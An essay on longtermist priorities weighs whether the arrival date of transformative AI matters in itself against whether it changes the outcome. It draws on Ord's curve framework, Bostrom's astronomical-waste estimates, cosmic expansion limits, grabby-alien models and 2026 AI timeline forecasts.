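# When transformative AI arrives and how well it goes: weighing the two in long-term priorities

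## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and people who think about the very long term disagree about what matters most in its arrival. Some care most about when it arrives, and want it sooner for its benefits or later to allow time to prepare. Others care most about what kind of future it leads to, and care about the date only where it affects that future. The disagreement matters in practice because money, research time and political effort used to change the date cannot also be used to improve what follows.

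On a long enough timescale, the date when transformative AI arrives looks trivial. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) points out that Earth could stay habitable for humans for another billion years, and that stars will go on forming for trillions. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion years. Yet the people who worry most about AI's long-run effects argue over months. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity in November 2026 that there was a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. His view is an outlier, and even most of his colleagues in AI safety expect such extreme risks in a few years, not months.

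The puzzle comes from running three questions together. The first is whether the date matters in itself. If two histories were identical except that everything from the arrival of transformative AI onwards happened a year later in one of them, would the later history be worse, and by how much? The second is whether the date matters because it changes the outcome. If engineers use an extra year to fix a dangerous flaw in their systems, that year may determine whether civilisation survives. The third is how the date affects people now alive, the subject of a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A patient with an incurable cancer may live to see a cure if the AI that finds it comes in 2028, but will not if it comes in 2038, however either date affects the next billion years.

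It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Someone who calls a ten-year delay negligible on a cosmic scale is talking about the date in itself. The reply that patients will die in those ten years is true but does not refute that claim. The phrase "astronomical waste" has also been used for different things. Bostrom introduced it in 2003 for the value that humanity loses by using the universe's resources later than it could. According to *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, writers on the long-term future now typically use the phrase for a different kind of loss, the loss from extinction or from a future that goes badly.

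### Terms

Whether AI counts as transformative depends on its effects, not its design or test scores. AI that ran most of the world's laboratories and produced a century's discoveries in a decade would count, but a chatbot that saved office workers an hour a day would not. Some forecasters expect AI to become transformative soon. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact within a decade than the industrial revolution had.

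*Timing* means the date when developers build transformative AI and put it to use. People who talk about AI "timelines" often mean a different date. The blogger Zvi lists several in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, including when a system first has a given capability, when AI has taken over AI research, when AI has a particular effect in the physical world, and when we reach a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return could come well before any visible transformation, and anyone who hopes to influence the outcome has to act before then.

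An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered pandemic that kills everyone and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *Outcome quality* is how good the long-run future is, given that civilisation survives the transition to transformative AI. If two civilisations both lasted a billion years, one with nearly all its members free and flourishing would have better outcome quality than one with most of its members in servitude.

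*Lock-in* is a state in which values, institutions or holders of power stay the same for a very long time. A constitution that AI systems enforce and that nobody can amend would be an example. Lock-in need not be bad, since a ban on slavery might also be locked in. But a bad enough lock-in is an existential catastrophe, so the two terms overlap.

*Pure time preference* means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, saving one life now counts for as much as saving about 145 lives in five hundred years. Discounting the future because it may never come, or because people may be richer by then, is not pure time preference. Whether the date of transformative AI matters in itself depends heavily on this rate. At 1%, delaying the whole future by a year loses about 1% of its value. If the rate is zero, the loss is only what physically decays or moves out of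 reach during that year, which is a tiny share of the total.

The last question is whose interests count. The *impersonal view* counts the value of everyone who may ever live, including people whose existence depends on present choices. On this view, the worst thing about extinction in 2030 would be the enormous number of later lives that never happened. A *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Extinction in 2030 would then be a disaster for the roughly eight billion people it killed, but the later lives that never happened would add nothing to the loss. Moving the date of transformative AI would change who meets whom and which children are born, so in practice a person-affecting view mostly counts people already alive.

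How far apart the two views are depends on how many people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill reproduce a set of deliberately conservative estimates. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, there will be some 10^14 future people, more than ten thousand for each person now living. The figure is 10^27 if humanity spreads through the solar system, and 10^45 if it fills the Milky Way with digital minds. These estimates are very uncertain, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario given any credence tends to dominate the average. But it is hard to avoid the asymmetry they describe, in which a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a much larger and longer-lived civilisation can multiply it a hundredfold. Their main argument measures value by total welfare, an impersonal standard,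 and they argue that their conclusion still holds under several ways of relaxing that standard.

### When people expect it

Most published forecasts are of capabilities, not of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and each group has its own milestone.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting events). The Institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

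The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, studies the automation of AI research. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, used the Automated Coder as its milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept that milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and moved their dates slightly earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used two stronger milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would choose an all-AI research staff over the best human researchers without AI, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also shortened his timeline for human-level AI that autumn, according to Tom's Guide's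 *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | Experts: median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters: median 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely, by the median of each group) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Not clear at the time |
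| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Brendan Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
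| Tom's Guide, October 2026 | AGI, in Hassabis's looser sense | 2028 or 2029 | None given |

The forecasts' conditions matter as much as their dates. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The Institute's question doesn't include that condition, so panellists who expect regulation to delay AI can account for it in their answers. However, its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the median would be later, by a rough estimate between 2050 and 2065.

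A report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, prompted the AI Futures Project's sharp move towards earlier dates in November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. Lifland and his co-authors also say that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Zvi thinks the forecast moved in the right direction, but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

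Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the fast forecasts rely on benchmarks of tidy tasks with clear right answers. He says data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it completing much shorter pieces of real work than those forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. His evidence comes mostly from companies other than Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed data, so the two sides may partly be describing different firms.

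There is also reason to doubt the later dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Experts in the Institute's own survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. These short-run underestimates make 2050 look more like a late estimate than a central one, though they do not show that it is wrong for a much more demanding milestone. The evidence still allows a range from about a year to several decades.

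The Institute also asked the panel where AI would stand in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological impact, a question closer to transformative AI as defined above. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, the highest of any level, which is comparable to electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, comparable to agriculture, and 11% to level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 plausibly match or exceed the industrial revolution, which would put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at about one in three.

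### An example with numbers

Suppose, for example, that deploying transformative AI today would carry a one-off 20% chance of existential catastrophe, called the *transition risk*. Suppose too that each year of waiting lowers this risk by 10% of its level at the start of that year. This 10% is the *rate of safety progress*. The risk would then be 18% after one year and 16.2% after two.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Something other than transformative AI might cause an existential catastrophe during the wait. In the example, this *background risk* is 0.1% a year. Meanwhile, the *affectable universe*, the region that something leaving Earth today at up to the speed of light could ever reach, shrinks. As space expands and stars burn down, the resources within reach decline, in the example by 2 parts in 10 billion a year.

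All four numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Greaves and MacAskill cite work implying that if humanity faced only natural risks, its expected future would be at least 87,000 years, a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 87,000. The background risk of 0.1% is about 87 times higher, so it mainly represents dangers that people create, such as war and engineered disease. The EA Forum entry puts the yearly cosmic loss at about 1 part in 10 billion, on the grounds that the universe has lasted about 10 billion years and is unlikely to lose its value much faster than that. The example uses double that rate, but the difference is tiny compared with the other numbers.

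The spread of forecasts also matters. If safety work cut the risk by a tenth every year from now on, AI that arrived a year from now would carry a transition risk of 18%, and one further year of delay would remove 1.8 percentage points. AI that arrived in 24 years, around the panel's median, would carry a risk of about 1.6%, and a further year would remove 0.16 points. An extra year would therefore improve the chance of survival about eleven times as much for someone who expects AI in 2027 as for someone who expects it in 2050. Assuming steady progress for a quarter of a century is optimistic, though, because some safety research may have to wait until the systems it concerns exist.

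### The order of the steps

The first question is what kind of change a shift in date is, because a delay that makes all of history happen later differs from one that changes its course. The second is how much value a delay would lose on a cosmic scale. If the loss were large, the date could matter in itself, even against big gains in safety. Next is how extra time would affect the outcome, first the chance of survival, then the quality of a surviving future, then who would hold power at each date and what they could make permanent. The interests of people alive now need separate treatment, since a person-affecting view can reverse a verdict that the impersonal view supports. Once we know which direction would be an improvement, we can ask whether anyone can change the date in practice and what would have to be given up to do so. The last question is how to divide effort between the date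 and the outcome, because that depends on all the other answers.

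## Decide what kind of change a shift in date is

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a way to distinguish a history that is only delayed from one that changes course, and to compare their value. The chapter is in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics of the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

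Ord draws the future as a curve. The horizontal axis is time, and the height of the curve is the value humanity produces per year. The area under the curve, from now until humanity ends, is the total value of the future, which equals the average height times the duration. Ord leaves open what counts as value. A classical utilitarian would measure the height as happiness minus suffering, but someone else could subtract for inequality or add for art and knowledge. He applies no pure time preference.

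Nobody knows the shape of the real curve, but an invented one can show how the sums work. Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year now and 1,000 a year at its end, and averages 800 a year over the whole future. Suppose also that this future lasts a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. The whole future is then worth 800 million units.

### Four ways to change the curve

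An *advancement* moves the whole future curve earlier by a fixed amount of time. If that amount is one year, everything due in 2050 happens in 2049, and everything due in 3050 in 3049. A *speed-up* squeezes the curve horizontally, so the time saved keeps growing. For example, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every date. Saving a species would be a gain if its existence is worth a fixed amount each year. An *enhancement* multiplies the curve, for example by making every moment 1% better. The most plausible candidate for an enhancement is an improvement in humanity's values shortly before they become locked in. Each change has an opposite, and the opposite of an advancement is a delay.

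An advancement is easy to confuse with a speed-up, especially with AI. Agriculture made later progress faster, but it arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks it would have come anyway. Starting it early was therefore an advancement. Building transformative AI early is probably an advancement too, while several companies are trying to build it. AI might make research run ten times faster, but if it was coming anyway, building it a year sooner only brings the faster research forward by a year.

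Gains and enhancements face the same difficulty. A scientist who makes a discovery has not permanently raised the curve if a rival would have made it five years later. Ord thinks this disqualifies many supposed enhancements. Preventing an existential catastrophe more easily qualifies as a lasting change, because such a catastrophe is by definition irreversible, or nearly so.

### What a year's advancement is worth

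To value a one-year advancement, Ord divides the future into three pieces. By default, humanity gets the first two: A, the first year from now, and B, everything after that year until humanity ends. C is the further year that humanity would have had if it had not ended then.

Suppose first that the end date is fixed, for instance because the sun burns out. If everything moves a year earlier, humanity skips A (one year at the present rate), goes through B a year early, and gains C (one year at the final rate). The change in value is C minus A, or 1,000 − 1 = 999 units.

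Now suppose the end date moves too. Perhaps humanity will one day invent something that destroys it soon afterwards, and faster progress brings that invention forward by a year. Humanity then has no time for C and gets only B. It loses A, so the change is −1 × 1 = −1 unit.

The result is negative even if the curve only ever rises, in which case the advanced curve is at least as high as the default one for nearly the whole future. Reaching each level a year early adds 999 units over the climb from 1 to 1,000, but the final year, worth 1,000, is missing, so the total is again −1. Ord allows one exception: if humanity currently does more harm than good, as someone might believe because of factory farming, skipping a year at the present rate is an improvement.

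Neither answer depends on the length of the future. Piece B is nearly the whole future, but humanity gets it with or without the advancement, so it cancels out. If the example lasted a billion years instead of a million, with the same heights, the advancement would still be worth 999 or −1. A longer future would make the advancement worth more only if humanity also reached greater heights. A one-year delay reverses the signs, losing 999 units if the end is fixed and gaining 1 if the end moves.

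An advancement might also fade before humanity ends, with history returning to its default schedule. Ord calculates the value of this kind of advancement by taking the rate of value when the effect fades, subtracting the present rate, and multiplying the result by the time gained. The answer is the same whether or not the end date is fixed. It is greatest if the effect fades at humanity's peak, because a lead that lasted into the decline would also bring the decline forward.

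### How an advancement compares with a cut in risk

In the table, v(t) is the height of the curve at time t, T is the length of the future and m is the average height.

| Change | New curve | Change in value | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by d years, fixed end | v(t + d) | (v(T) − v(0)) × d | One year: 999 |
| Advancement by d years, moving end | v(t + d) | −v(0) × d | One year: −1 |
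| Speed-up by a factor s, fixed end | v(s × t) | (v(T) − m) × (1 − 1/s) × T | 1% faster: about 2 million |
| Speed-up by a factor s, moving end | v(s × t) | −m × (1 − 1/s) × T | 1% faster: about −7.9 million |
| Gain of g | v(t) + g | g × T | One unit: 1 million |
| Enhancement by a factor k | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × m × T | 0.1% better: 800,000 |
| Cut of p in near-term extinction risk | v(t), with a better chance of having it | p × m × T | 0.1 percentage points: 800,000 |

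For the last row, Ord assumes that the risk occurs right now and that a catastrophe would leave nothing of value. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is then worth a thousandth of 800 million units, or 800,000. The other rows assume that humanity survives. If there is a 20% chance that it won't, their expected values fall by a fifth, to about 799 for the fixed-end advancement and 800,000 for the gain, while the value of the cut in risk stays the same.

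The cut in risk is therefore worth at least 800 times as much as a whole year's advancement with a fixed end. Ord suggests that moving all of civilisation forward by a year might take roughly the combined effort of everyone alive for a year, and that real opportunities are more likely to advance it by days. Cutting the chance of extinction by about 1.25 in a million would match the full year's advancement. If the future lasts a billion years, the figure is about 1.25 in a billion.

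An advancement could compete if the curve kept rising steeply to the end. If value grew by 2% a year forever, arriving a year early would make every later moment about 2% better, so the advancement would work like an enhancement. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long. Physical limits suggest growth closer to the cube of time, as a civilisation spreads through space. Value per year at the end would then be only four times the average, and over a million years a one-year advancement would be worth the same as an improvement in survival of about four in a million.

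### Whether faster progress is good depends on what ends humanity

The usual case for faster progress is that science, technology and better values have made lives longer, freer and richer, so the sooner the next improvements come the better. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord points out that historical evidence of these benefits doesn't show whether progress also brings forward humanity's end. Moving everything forward a year is good if the end will come from an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun, but it just loses a year if the end will come from war, decadence or using up resources too soon. He thinks economists have missed this problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always more to bring forward, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme in which the debt never comes due. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is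 more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing that progress is bad.

Someone who is unsure which kind of end to expect can average over both. In the example, an advancement gains 999 units if the end is fixed and loses 1 if the end moves, so its expected value is positive as long as a fixed end is more than 0.1% likely. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blog post replying to Ord, also favours acting as if the end is fixed. It argues that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably badly governed, confined to a small region and short-lived, so most of the value would lie in futures that last until some outside event ends them, where faster progress helps.

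The post acknowledges that the bet fails if self-inflicted ends are likely enough, for example if they are 15 times as likely and the other futures are only 10 times as valuable. The case for the bet is stronger than this example suggests. On Ord's formula, the loss when the end moves is one year of value at today's rate, however valuable the rest of that future is, so self-inflicted ends in the example would have to be 999 times as likely for the bet to fail. A more serious problem, which the post also raises, is that going faster may make a self-inflicted end more likely. An added extinction risk of 1.25 in a million would cancel the benefit, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small. So even if averaging shows that a pure advancement is good, that is weak evidence that any real acceleration would be good.

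**Pure time preference** makes an advancement look good whatever ends humanity. If the advancement also brings the end forward, its benefits come while humanity is still progressing and the loss comes in the last year. Someone who discounts later benefits at 1% a year gives a loss a thousand years away about a twenty-thousandth of its full weight, and a loss a million years away effectively none. Ord replies that this rests the case for progress on "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", which few of its supporters would want to defend. He also cites evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when a benefit goes to someone else, such as their children or future generations. His reply will not persuade someone who sincerely holds the discount rate, but that person has a reason to want nearly everything good sooner and needs no theory of the long-term future to favour the advancement.

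Ord points out that an advancement might avoid the dangers of the period it skips. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) develops the idea. If the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on which technologies exist, a civilisation that leaps from one level of technology to a higher one never runs the risks of the levels between. If a one-year leap avoided a full year of the 0.1% background risk from the running example, it would be worth about 800,000 units, which makes the loss of a single unit negligible.

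This is probably the best reply to Ord, but it works only if the danger comes from time spent at a level of technology. If the danger comes from taking a step, such as switching on a new kind of system for the first time, then taking the step earlier doesn't avoid it. The transition risk from AI in the running example is a one-off danger of this sort. The reply also works only if the world is on course to become ever safer, since otherwise a catastrophe is certain at either speed. One reason to expect such a course, given in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version, is that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

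Faster progress could also let humanity deflect asteroids or survive a supervolcano sooner. Ord replies that there is little natural risk to remove, while progress seems to be creating larger risks of its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural catastrophes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, a tighter limit than the 1 in 87,000 mentioned earlier. Even so, complete protection one year sooner would be worth up to about 920 units in the example, far more than the 1 unit lost when the end date moves. So this protection could be enough to make an advancement good, provided that the same progress added less than about one in a million to the risk from human causes. As Ord says, this would be a new argument, about how long humanity lasts instead of how well people live.

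The framework assumes that value can be at least roughly quantified and that each part of it occurs at a particular time. Many views in population ethics fit these assumptions, including the total view and some person-affecting views. A view that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, and it can reverse the verdict on an advancement with a moving end. If the present rate of value is low because lives now are worse than later ones, skipping a year of them raises the average, so the advancement becomes an improvement. The framework also doesn't fit views on which each extra person adds less value the more people there will ever be. On those views, preventing extinction would still matter, but its value would not rise in proportion to the length of the future. The framework leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, so it can't represent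 the objection that haste is wrong because no company may gamble with other people's lives.

### When AI moves and the rest of civilisation does not

The 999 and the −1 are values for a change in which everything moves together, including science, wealth, laws and moral norms, so neither is the value of getting transformative AI a year sooner. A change in the date of AI mostly moves AI. If it arrives in 2028 instead of 2038, it arrives among the laws, safety techniques and international agreements of 2028. Advancing all of civilisation by a year might take a year of everyone's work, but a shortage of chips or a new licensing rule could plausibly move the date of AI by a year without moving most of the world with it.

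Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this can matter, even though their main argument favours acceleration. In one of their examples, the yearly danger is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as protective policies and tools improve. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough, but that chance can fall to zero if technology grows faster while the safety factor shrinks at the same rate as before.

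In the running example, one year of waiting cuts the transition risk from 20% to 18%. On the invented curve, those two percentage points are worth 16 million units, about 16,000 times the most that a uniform one-year delay could lose. (This ignores the background risk during the year, which would slightly reduce the benefit.) If the year also let people improve the values that AI then locked in, so that every later moment was 1% better, that would add up to 8 million units. Lower risk raises the chance of having the curve at all, better values change its shape, and both effects grow with the length of the future.

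People who want a delay can make the same mistake. If a moratorium on AI also stopped safety research, and no law or institution improved during it, the transition risk would still be 20% when it ended. The world would have gained little beyond an extra year at the present rate, and might have lost a much better year at the end. Delay helps in the running example only because the risk falls by a tenth each year, and that happens only if people do the work that lowers it.

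The mistake does not always favour those who want to go slower. Faster progress in defensive technology or collective wisdom could lower existential risk, and Ord thinks progress would need uneven effects like these to beat direct work on risk. The essay for Forethought calls this differential progress and concludes that if advancing everything would be bad overall, but advancing some things would be good, then advancing the remaining things must be worse than advancing everything. For transformative AI, we therefore need to know which other developments move with the date and which do not, as well as how far the date moves.

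Even if all of civilisation were delayed in step, the universe would certainly keep expanding on the same schedule, so the affectable universe would shrink. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, an EA Forum post about a chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, points out that this loss is a fixed share of everything humanity could later use. It therefore lowers the whole curve in proportion, like an enhancement in reverse, and it grows with the length of the future, unlike the loss from a pure delay.

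## Calculate what a delay costs on a cosmic scale

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how much value would be lost by settling space late. He concluded that safety should take priority over speed in developing advanced technology, even though the losses from delay are enormous.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, if an advanced civilisation settled it. He takes it to contain about 10^13 stars. He cites an estimate that computers built around one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. Computers across the supercluster could therefore run about 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, a century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second of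 delay.

A second estimate counts biological humans instead of simulated minds. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and each second of delay would lose over 10^13 potential lives, more than a thousand times the present world population.

A utilitarian who wants as much total welfare as possible has more reason to care whether anyone ever settles the supercluster than how soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could realistically cause last years or decades. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

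He doesn't show his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If value builds up evenly over a usable future of T years, a delay of D years loses D/T of that value. If a 10-million-year delay loses 1%, the usable future is a billion years, which is a cautious estimate because galaxies last several billion.

This also explains how the loss can be vast in absolute terms but negligible as a share of the total. A century of delay loses 10^38 simulated lives, but a billion years contains ten million centuries and so about 10^45 lives, which makes the loss one part in ten million. Packing more minds around each star would raise the loss and the total by the same factor, so Bostrom's two estimates give the same exchange rate between speed and safety even though they differ by a factor of 10^16.

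All of this assumes the impersonal view. Bostrom thought speed mattered more for people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, his 2026 paper, focuses on those people and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

### What moves out of reach each year

Cosmology allows a better estimate than the round figure of a billion years. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Toby Ord calculates how much of the universe a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, and how quickly that region shrinks.

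Space is expanding, so galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together move apart, like marks on a stretching rubber band. Under the standard cosmological model, the expansion is accelerating, and distances between such galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A spacecraft or a beam of light heading for a remote galaxy has to cross the space that exists when it leaves and the space that appears along the way. It can reach a galaxy that is near enough, but not one beyond a certain distance, because new space appears ahead faster than even light can cross it.

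The affectable universe is therefore a sphere around us with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe.

The radius of the reachable universe shrinks by about one light year each year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the yearly loss of volume is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or close to one part in 5 billion, which is the 2 parts in 10 billion used in the running example. About three galaxies move out of reach every year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and losing 1% would take about 50 million years. The loss becomes severe only over far longer periods, reaching about 20% after a billion years and 80% after 10 billion. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain.

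Ord warns that the standard model may be wrong about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If dark energy grows stronger over time, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and an early start would matter more. If it weakens enough, the limit on how many galaxies we can reach would disappear, and an early start would matter less. The measurements Ord used agreed with the standard model to within about 10%, which didn't rule out either possibility.

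### How small a gain in survival cancels the loss

On this calculation, a delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival proportionally more than it lowers the value of surviving. In the running example, the chance of survival starts at 80% and a century's delay loses 2 parts in 100 million of the future's value. The delay therefore needs to raise the chance of survival by only 1.6 in 100 million, which is 80% of 2 in 100 million. The table repeats the calculation for other delays, with Bostrom's implied billion-year future for comparison.

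| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Gain in survival that cancels it | The same gain on Bostrom's billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2 in a billion | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 125 million |
| 100 years | 2 in 100 million | 1 in 62.5 million | 1 in 12.5 million |
| 1,000 years | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.16 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

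Under Ord's cosmology, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% is worth a delay of about 60 million years. Bostrom's estimate of "over 10 million" years was, if anything, too low.

In the running example, ten years of safety work cut the transition risk from 20% to about 7%. That 13-point reduction is about 80 million times what is needed to make up for the cosmic expansion lost in the delay. If lost expansion were the only downside, waiting would make sense for about 175 years, until another year of work lowered the risk by less than 2 in 10 billion. Other downsides of waiting would matter long before then.

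Bostrom overstates the point a little when he writes that even the slightest effect on the chance of settlement outweighs any effect on its date. A safety measure that took a century and improved the chance of survival by one in a billion would not be worth the delay. A more serious limitation is that the table helps only if we know whether a delay raises or lowers the risk. The small loss from waiting is no reason to expect that waiting is safe. If waiting makes a catastrophe more likely, even by one in 100 million, it makes settlement both later and less likely.

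### Slower spacecraft and burning stars

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated how many galaxies humanity could reach with probes that coast after launch, slow down with a rocket when they arrive, and build copies of themselves. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%. Nobody has built a spacecraft that travels close to any of these speeds.

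Slower spacecraft can reach a smaller region, but a delay loses almost the same share of it, because the reachable region and the yearly loss shrink together. Ord finds nearly the same proportions for any steady speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. Below about 0.2%, a civilisation might never leave the Milky Way. The expansion of space would then take nothing out of its reach, since gravity holds the Milky Way together.

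The possibility of better spacecraft is a reason for patience. Going from 50% to 80% of the speed of light multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, while waiting 10 billion years divides it by about five. Even a civilisation that needed all that time to build the faster probes would reach slightly more galaxies than if it had launched the slower ones immediately.

The whole calculation assumes that delaying transformative AI by a year also delays space settlement by a year. Armstrong and Sandberg give some support for this, because in their scenario very little time passes between having the technology and setting off. Self-replicating machines dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into solar collectors around the sun, and launching probes to every reachable galaxy then takes at most six hours of the sun's output. The six-hour figure assumes a replicator weighing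 only 30 grams, and with a 500-tonne one the launches could take up to 11,400 years. If something like that held up departure regardless of when AI arrived, delaying AI might not delay the probes, and the cosmic loss from delay would be even smaller.

Delay also wastes starlight. A star like the sun shines for around 10 billion years, so leaving it unused for a year wastes about one ten-billionth of its light. Adding all of that to the loss from expansion would raise the yearly loss from 2 to about 3 parts in 10 billion. This gives timing slightly more weight, but it probably overstates the loss, because a civilisation may have much better sources of energy than starlight. Stars release less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while Ord points out that dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7%.

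It might prefer to save most of its energy for later. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is now, so the same store of energy could in principle run a trillion times as much computation. Other researchers have disputed whether this would work, and Ord notes that hardware may never function in such cold. But if most of the value comes from computing in the distant future, the priority is to secure the resources before they recede, and starting to use them a year later would lose almost none of that value.

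### If other civilisations claim space first

The expansion of space is putting galaxies out of our reach, but other civilisations could take them faster. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues model "grabby" aliens, who expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

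The argument starts from the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early in the universe's history. If evolution must get through several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation, the chance of success rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, around stars that outlive the sun. Grabby aliens would explain why we appeared so early, because once they have filled the universe, no empty regions remain where new civilisations could arise.

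Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps from the history of life on Earth, and how often grabby civilisations appear by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one. We see no such civilisations in the sky, and slow ones would be visible long before they arrived, so Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand very fast. On their estimates, these civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

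This increases the loss from delay. Suppose two civilisations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, and one starts a year late. The border between them then lies half a light year closer to the late starter, which loses a layer of that thickness on every side. Hanson's range, combined with Ord's figure for the density of galaxies, implies a territory between about 280 million and 1.9 billion light years in radius. A year's delay would lose between 0.8 and 5 parts in a billion of it, about 4 to 27 times the loss from expansion. At the upper end, the chance of survival would have to rise by about 1 in 2.4 million to make up for a century's delay. That is still far less than the two percentage points gained from a single year's delay in the running example.

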